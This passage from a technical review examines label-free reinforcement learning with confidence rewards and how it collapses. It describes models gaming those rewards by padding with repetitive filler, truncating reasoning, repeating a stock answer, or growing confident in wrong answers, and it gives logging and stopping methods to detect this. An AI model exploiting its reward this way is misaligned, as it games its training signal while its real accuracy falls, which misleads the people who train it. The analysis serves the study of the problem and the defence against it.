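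The two Qwen3 models are almost certainly the versions already trained to reason at length, although Zhang and colleagues call them base models. Before training with confidence rewards, Qwen3-4B solved half of the 2025 AIME problems in the test, and the sample outputs from Qwen3-1.7B contain thousands of tokens of hesitant reasoning. Much of the two models' improvement on MATH500 probably came from finishing within its limit of 3,072 tokens. On AIME, where the limit was 20,480, training with token entropy as the reward lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 30.8%. All the AIME scores are multiples of 1/26, so this is a loss of five problems.

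### Why responses grew in some studies and shrank in others

Averaged scores led to padding in He and colleagues' experiment and to short responses in the code study. The same score can reward both. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens of reasoning with a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and a 200-token answer at 0.1, for an overall mean of 0.43. Deleting 900 tokens of the reasoning lowers the mean to 0.23, and so does adding about 1,300 tokens of filler at 0.05. Because both changes improve the score equally, whether the model pads or shortens its responses depends on what it already tends to write.

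The table lists what happened with averaged entropy or log-probability rewards.

| Study | Model | Task | KL penalty | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Maths | None | Padded with repetition |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 0.005 | Longer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 0.005 | Training collapsed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Maths | 0.005 | Shorter in the published examples |
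| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Code | None | Much shorter by step 100 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Code | None | Shorter |

The KL penalty does not explain the difference, because responses grew and shrank both with and without it. Jin and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.005 on the distilled model, and responses still shrank to between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. Zhao and colleagues give their penalty as 0.005 in the text but 0.0005 in a list of settings.

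The task alone doesn't explain the shortening either. Qwen3-1.7B gave shorter answers on maths, so shortening isn't specific to code. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems with self-certainty for 50 steps, the model began to add plans before its code and explanations after it.

Whether a model is a base model or a distilled one also doesn't clearly predict the outcome. Responses from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct shrank, although it is not a distilled reasoning model. Qwen2.5-3B had opposite outcomes in two studies that trained it on the same maths problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the collapses they observed as a sudden drop in response length with extremely large gradients. This pattern may indicate a numerical failure rather than a learned exploit.

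Starting length is a more promising explanation, though not mainly because long responses leave little room for filler. Under a limit of 8,192 tokens, a model that already writes 7,300 can add only about 900, so added filler could make up no more than 11% of the response. But when Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about twice the limit, the responses still became short. Long traces may instead shrink because they contain more uncertain text to remove, while base models are more likely to produce loops that training can reinforce. None of the four studies tested this by starting the same model from short and from long responses.

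Responses can also shrink and then grow during a single run. In the appendix of the code study, the runs with 16 rollouts that used token entropy, mean log-probability or the top-two gap ended at steps 150 to 170, with responses of 8,000 tokens or more and almost no entropy. Runs with 8 or 12 rollouts ended with short responses. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of rollouts. However, their main results, also with 16 rollouts, show short responses at step 100. If these were the same runs, the model first cut its reasoning and later added predictable text, and the runs with fewer rollouts may have stopped before that happened. Comparing the runs at equal numbers of steps would show whether the number of rollouts or the length of training explains the difference.

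### Why self-certainty ranked both best and worst

Self-certainty was one of the two most stable rewards in He and colleagues' comparison but had the lowest final accuracy in the code study. Part of the contradiction comes from the code study's main setting. The table shows final LiveCodeBench accuracy for different numbers of rollouts.

| Rollouts | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Mean log-probability | Top-two gap |
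|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6% | 13.1% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| 12 | 14.2% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 9.3% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.3% |

With 8 rollouts, the number He and colleagues used, self-certainty ranked first. With 8 or 12 rollouts, its responses stayed at 3,000 tokens or more, compared with fewer than 1,400 for the other rewards. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of between one and two points, so only the 9.3% clearly differs from the rest.

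The low score with 16 rollouts also comes from the longest self-certainty run, which lasted 200 steps, compared with 80 for 8 rollouts and 70 for 12. It may reflect longer training as much as more rollouts. Training time is the more likely explanation because He et al. found that self-certainty was stable at every number of rollouts they tried, though they used a different model and task.

How well a confidence reward works also depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same problems and penalty throughout, self-certainty was the only reward that did not collapse on Qwen2.5-3B, but it had the lowest MATH500 accuracy on both Qwen3 models. Self-certainty can still do well on a model that reasons at length. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on code, it reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, ahead of token entropy at 37.3% and even the test-based reward at 34.6%.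 The two studies used different tasks and very different token limits, and either difference could have changed the ranking.

He et al. compared the distilled model from the code study with Qwen2.5-1.5B using only the majority-vote reward. The distilled model was much more stable. More than 80% of its rewards stayed correct throughout training, while the figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero. So distilled models aren't fragile under every label-free reward. The comparison doesn't show how they respond to self-certainty, because majority voting doesn't directly reward a model for removing uncertain reasoning.

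A missing KL penalty is an unlikely cause. The runs by He and colleagues also lacked one by default, and Zhang and colleagues' runs included one, yet self-certainty still ranked lowest on their Qwen3 models. In the code study, adding the penalty left accuracy at 13.0%, but that figure is from step 80, and Jin and colleagues compare it with 9.3% at step 200 of the run without the penalty.

The effects of task, starting length and distillation on self-certainty have therefore not been tested separately. Separating them would require training a base model and its distilled version on both maths and code, with the same rollouts, token limit and number of steps. Without that experiment, a ranking of confidence rewards on one model is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

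## Detecting and limiting collapse during training

A confidence reward rises both when a model improves and when it learns to exploit the reward, so the reward curve alone can't show which has happened. Users also need to log several other quantities, at least one of which must be measured against correct answers.

### What to log

Accuracy can peak early. In the main code runs by Jin and colleagues, it peaked between steps 30 and 50 with all four confidence rewards, so it is worth measuring every ten steps. Each measurement should include:

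- the average confidence score before group normalization, because group-relative advantages always average zero
- the mean token entropy, even if the reward is a different score
- the mean response length, and the share of responses that reach the token limit
- a repetition ratio, such as the share of four-word sequences that already occurred earlier in the same response
- the share of responses with a readable answer
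- the most common final answer across all questions, and how often it occurs
- accuracy on a small labelled set that training never uses

With 200 labelled questions and one response to each, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Using the same questions at each evaluation and sampling several responses to each question makes it possible to detect smaller changes.

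If some training problems have known answers, two measures from He and colleagues are also useful. Label accuracy is the share of problems for which the majority answer, or the most confident response, is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward matches the reward that a known answer would give. Reward accuracy can be high even when label accuracy is zero, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority answer still correctly receives no reward. Zuo and colleagues call these cases "lucky hits".

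A fall in label accuracy may be the earliest sign of collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on maths with the majority-vote reward. Label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when they left out the problems with wrong majority answers, which suggests that these answers caused the collapse.

### Which patterns to look for

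No single measurement identifies an exploit, but combinations of them usually do. The reward rises in every row of this table.

| What is happening | Entropy | Length | Repetition | Share with an answer | Labelled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Falls slowly | Changes gradually | Low | Rises or stays high | Rises |
| Repetitive filler | Falls toward zero | Rises, often to the limit | Rises | Falls if loops reach the limit | Falls |
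| Truncated reasoning | Falls | Falls sharply | Low or slightly higher | High | May rise, then falls |
| An easier task added | Falls | Jumps within a few steps | Low | High | Drops suddenly |
| One stock answer | Falls | Varies | Low | High | Falls toward zero |
| Growing certainty in wrong answers | Falls | Steady | Low | High | Flat or falling |

Tracking the most common answer across questions reveals the stock-answer exploit, in which the model gives the same answer to different questions. Reading 20 responses at each measurement helps catch cases where the model adds a task to its response, which can look like longer reasoning in the averages. Entropy is a less reliable sign of collapse when self-certainty is the reward, because self-certainty can rise while entropy stays high.

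Response length needs both a lower and an upper alarm threshold, because confidence rewards shortened responses in some code runs and drove them to the token limit in others. In the runs with short responses, what Jin and colleagues call trajectory entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 by step 100, while it was 0.92 in the run with program tests.

### Testing whether the score still separates right from wrong

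A confidence reward is useful only while correct responses tend to score higher than incorrect ones. The rank-biserial correlation r measures this by comparing every correct response with every incorrect one:

r = (pairs in which the correct response scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / all pairs

The statistic r equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 1 means perfect separation, 0 means none, and a negative value means that incorrect responses score higher more often than correct ones. Suppose three correct responses to a question have self-certainties of 24.3, 24.1 and 23.6, and five incorrect ones have 24.2, 23.9, 23.7, 23.5 and 23.4. The correct response scores higher in 11 of the 15 pairs and lower in 4, so r = (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47.

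The Mann–Whitney U test computes a p-value from the same comparisons. The p-value is a poor metric to track because it also depends on the number of responses, so a tiny difference can be highly significant in a large sample.

Since training compares responses to the same question, r should be calculated within each question and then averaged. Questions with only correct or only incorrect responses are excluded because they have no correct-incorrect pairs to compare. If 100 questions each have eight correct and eight incorrect responses, the average has a standard error of about 0.03 when the true value is zero. The number of usable questions should also be logged, because it falls as the model's answers become more uniform.

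The two studies that measured separation after training got opposite results. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect size on MATH500 after training on self-certainty than after training on true labels. Jin and colleagues found a smaller effect size on LiveCodeBench after training on any of the four confidence rewards than after training with program tests.

Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker separation to confidence rising for both correct and incorrect programs. But an equal rise in every score would leave r unchanged, so training must also have changed the order of the scores, with some incorrect programs rising above correct ones.

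The two studies differ in task and model, and probably in how far training had progressed. One pass through the 7,500 MATH problems takes Intuitor about 59 steps at its usual batch size, whereas Jin and colleagues measured separation at step 105, well after self-certainty's accuracy had peaked. Neither comparison isolates separation within a question, because Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one response per question, and Jin and colleagues pooled eight responses per problem across all problems. A user should therefore measure r on the untrained model and track it during training.

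### A worked log

The following log is illustrative, with invented numbers for a maths model trained on self-certainty.

| Step | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Length | Repetition | With an answer | Accuracy | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 0.55 | 1,200 | 0.01 | 78% | 48% | 0.28 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 0.46 | 1,050 | 0.01 | 93% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 40 | 18.8 | 0.38 | 980 | 0.01 | 97% | 59% | 0.26 |
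| 60 | 20.1 | 0.27 | 760 | 0.02 | 98% | 58% | 0.17 |
| 80 | 22.6 | 0.15 | 430 | 0.03 | 98% | 52% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.08 | 240 | 0.05 | 99% | 41% | 0.02 |

Accuracy rises by 11 points in the first 40 steps, but the share of responses with an answer rises by 19 points. Among responses that have an answer, accuracy stays at about 61%. The model has learned to finish its solutions. This is useful, but it won't keep raising accuracy once nearly every response has an answer.

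At step 60, accuracy has hardly changed, but responses are 22% shorter than at step 40, entropy is 29% lower, and r has fallen by about a third. These changes suggest truncated reasoning. By step 80, accuracy has dropped and the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, which confirms the diagnosis. The user should stop training there and go back to the checkpoint from step 40. If responses had instead grown to the length limit and become more repetitive, the diagnosis would be loops, but the remedy would be the same.

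A simple stopping rule is to save a checkpoint at every measurement and stop when accuracy on a labelled set has been clearly below its best value twice in a row. The final accuracy should be measured on a second labelled set, because the best checkpoint's accuracy on the set used to choose it tends to be slightly too high. Without labels, a cautious user could stop once entropy has halved and output length has changed by a third. Those thresholds are only a starting point, and they can't detect a model that is becoming more confident in wrong answers while its output length stays steady.

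### What changes the timing

He et al. varied four training settings, one at a time, for each of five rewards. The table shows their results for the majority-vote reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where one epoch takes about 270 steps.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 rollouts or fewer per problem | No collapse within the epoch |
| 16 rollouts | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 rollouts | Collapse within 180 steps |
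| Mini-batches of 1 instead of 64 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with noisier training |
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable label accuracy |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but a lower peak |

More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they made collapse happen earlier. He et al. suggest that extra rollouts also strengthen the push toward the majority answer. Small mini-batches are harmful because the rewards then reflect an earlier version of the model. Only self-certainty withstood changes to both the number of rollouts and the mini-batch size. Good settings delay collapse but don't prevent it, since even the run that combined the most stable settings collapsed near step 1,000.

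The code experiments also suggest limiting updates per batch. When Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch of rollouts instead of one, accuracy with self-certainty as the reward fell to 9.2% by step 103, about where it had ended at step 200 with one pass. Accuracy with token entropy as the reward fell to 8.3%. Three passes caused no similar drop when program tests were the reward, and accuracy reached 17.7% with a looser limit on each update.

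Their advice on temperature is less convincing. They recommend a high temperature, but final accuracy was lower at 1.2 than at 0.8 with all four confidence rewards. With self-certainty, it was 11.0% at 1.2 and 12.8% at 0.8, although peak accuracy was slightly higher at 1.2. He and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse on maths for the two entropy rewards and sequence probability. A high temperature may therefore help if the user stops training before collapse, but reduce accuracy if training continues too long.

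### Model Collapse Step

Models trained with the same reward can collapse at very different times. With majority vote as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on worked examples improved first and collapsed later. He and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true labels. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. A later step should mean that the model would gain more.

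They tested it on seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models. Models that collapsed later gained more on the 2024 AIME from an epoch of training with true labels. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the gap between a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in 256. That gap can be misleading on multiple-choice tests, where a model will get the right answer if it guesses enough times.

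Using mini-batches of 1 saves time by making the models collapse sooner. With this setting, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. All seven runs together would take about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training every model on true labels.

Detecting the collapse with reward accuracy requires labels, even though training doesn't. He and colleagues state that the measure needs no correct answers, but their formula compares each reward with the one based on the true answer. Labelling a random sample of each batch would probably be enough, because reward accuracy has to fall almost to zero.

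The evidence is also thin. The seven collapse steps form two clusters, one at 22 or below and the other at 112 or above. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the difference between these two groups of models. In other runs, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, so a late collapse doesn't always indicate a more capable model. The test seems best suited to rejecting models that collapse almost immediately.

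### Small training sets

The number of different training problems affected stability more than most other settings. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, using the majority vote as the reward. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the smaller sets were repeated more often. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to exploit the reward. The result at each of the three smallest sizes was the same across three random seeds.

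Training on a small set of problems did not cause collapse even when the majority votes were wrong. In another run, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was incorrect. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, and the model had become more confident in its wrong answers. Its accuracy on the separate AIME and AMC problems improved nonetheless.

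They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. A twofold difference seems small to separate a stable run from a collapsed one, so the amount of change may matter less than its direction.

The majority vote is relatively safe as a reward when training on the test questions themselves, because the sets are small. On the 40 problems of AMC, both the reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off. Small sets may not be as safe with other rewards or for code. When Jin and colleagues trained with confidence rewards on 279 programming problems, responses still became much shorter, though not until around step 70, and accuracy with self-certainty as the reward fell from 16% to 10%.

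### How training problems affect one another

The theorem on majority voting treats every problem separately, so it can't explain why adding problems causes collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. The simplest version has problems with two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit for plus on problem i is:

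zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is shared by all problems, and λ is the coupling strength. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

On each problem, the majority vote pushes the model toward the answer it already gives more often. With three samples per problem and a probability p of answering plus, the average push is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). If half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, their pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly toward plus, the model becomes more certain on the problems that lean toward plus and less certain on the others. While p is between 0.21 and 0.79, greater certainty strengthens the push, so the pushes toward plus outweigh those toward minus and move v further. Outside that range, greater certainty weakens the push, and the imbalance dies out.

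The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems make up their minds before the shared preference takes over. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, so settling them takes time proportional to N. The shared preference grows at a rate proportional to λ², however many problems there are. This gives a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

Here, δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance; a is how strongly the model initially prefers each problem's answer, measured as a logit; and F* is the maximum value of F. Above N_c, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

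Ding used simulations to estimate the numerator at about 2.64. If λ = 0.1 and each problem starts with a 62% preference, the formula gives 514 problems, close to the 536 observed in simulation. Doubling λ cut the observed number to about 100. In runs above the threshold, the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing. When every problem started with a preference above 79%, no answers changed, even after ten times as much training.

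To test the mechanism in a real network, Ding trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Swapping the two halves always reverses the correct answer. Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on both orders and subtracting one output from the other, which cancels any general preference for plus or minus. None of the 168 runs with this change collapsed. When Ding added back a shared preference about as strong as each problem's own effect or stronger, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that the shared direction caused collapse in this network.

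The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Predictions based on the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One reason is that the coupling between problems changes as the network learns. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping plus and minus equally common. It stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different arbitrary rule. Tracking only the most common answer would not reveal this kind of collapse.

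### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. and Jin et al. both call collapse inevitable. Ding's results suggest that collapse under majority voting depends on the number of problems, the model's initial confidence and how strongly the problems are coupled. This fits the stable runs on small sets, where each problem comes up so often that it can settle early, and the finding that base models with higher entropy collapse sooner.

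But Ding did not test a pretrained language model or any reward other than the majority vote, and the theory doesn't cover exploits such as truncated reasoning. Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee continued improvement. In the simulations below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its starting level. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), another paper from October, calls the question of when label-free training works "unsettled". It is safer to conclude that collapse is likely in long runs on many problems, and that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will occur.

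### Switching to verifiable rewards

One way to avoid collapse is to use a confidence reward only briefly, then continue with verifiable rewards. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from their runs with confidence rewards and trained each for 40 more steps, using program tests as the reward. The table shows LiveCodeBench accuracy, in most cases the best value reached. Training with program tests from the start gave 15.4%.

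| Reward before the switch | Switch at step 50 | Switch at step 105 | Trajectory entropy at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.14 |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% | 0.13 |
| Top-two gap | 14.6% | 14.2% | 0.13 |
| Mean log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% | 0.08 |

With self-certainty, switching at step 80 gave 12.5%, so most of the loss occurred between steps 50 and 80. Jin and colleagues conclude that training with tests can't repair a late checkpoint, and attribute this to lost entropy. Their results clearly support the claim about repair only for self-certainty. The token-entropy checkpoint had almost the same trajectory entropy, yet it recovered to within half a point of the early switch and was still improving. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a checkpoint can't recover.

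The early switch also had little benefit. The self-certainty run had already reached about 15.2% at step 50, so 40 steps with tests produced no measurable improvement. Switching early might still save some test runs, but the final model was no better than one trained on tests throughout. On maths, Zhao and colleagues found a small gain from training on self-certainty before true labels, but the result needs to be replicated.

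A model without an answer key may be able to check its own work if checking is easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then judged it under a second prompt, and that judgment served as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own judging, but reward accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and true accuracy kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. A short program could check these expressions perfectly, so the method would be more useful on tasks where no such program exists.

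### Mixing in a few labels

A user with a limited labelling budget can base rewards on true labels for some problems and on the majority vote for the rest in the same run. The choice of problems to label matters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training still collapsed when they chose these problems at random or by how the model's answers were distributed.

They propose choosing problems where a label would change the update most. Their measure, the Corrective Advantage Gap, is the distance between the advantages from the true answer and those from the majority vote:

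s = √ Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²

Here Aᵢ is rollout i's advantage when scored against the true answer, and Ãᵢ is its advantage when scored against the majority answer. In the bat-and-ball example, five rollouts answer ten cents, two give the correct five cents and one answers a dollar. The gap is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight rollouts, because the vote rewards the wrong answer and penalizes the correct one. If all eight answers were wrong, a label would give every rollout an advantage of zero, and the gap would be 2.83. If the majority were right, the gap would be zero. A label is therefore most valuable when the model sometimes finds the correct answer but usually gives a different one.

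Computing the gap requires the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict the gap from the model's internal activations, response lengths and the spread of its answers. They keep the majority vote where it seems reliable, get labels where the predicted gap is largest and drop the other problems. With labels for 20% of the problems, the method consistently did better than majority-vote training and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels.

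*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed labelled set to choose which unlabelled problems to trust. During training, it tracks the share of correct rollouts on labelled problems and the share that agree with the majority answer on unlabelled ones. After a warm-up on labelled data alone, it trains on the unlabelled problems whose curves are most similar to the average labelled curve.

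The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |

A thousand labels helped more than 45,000 unlabelled problems. Simply adding an entropy reward on 3,000 unlabelled problems gained only 0.6 points, and the selection step accounts for the other 2.6. That step's similarity measure is quite coarse, because Yang and colleagues use the cosine between two curves, which is high for almost any pair of positive curves. If labelled accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, an unlabelled problem whose agreement stays at 0.9 still has a similarity of 0.93. A model that was confidently wrong from the start could produce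 such a curve, so the method depends on where the user sets the cutoff.
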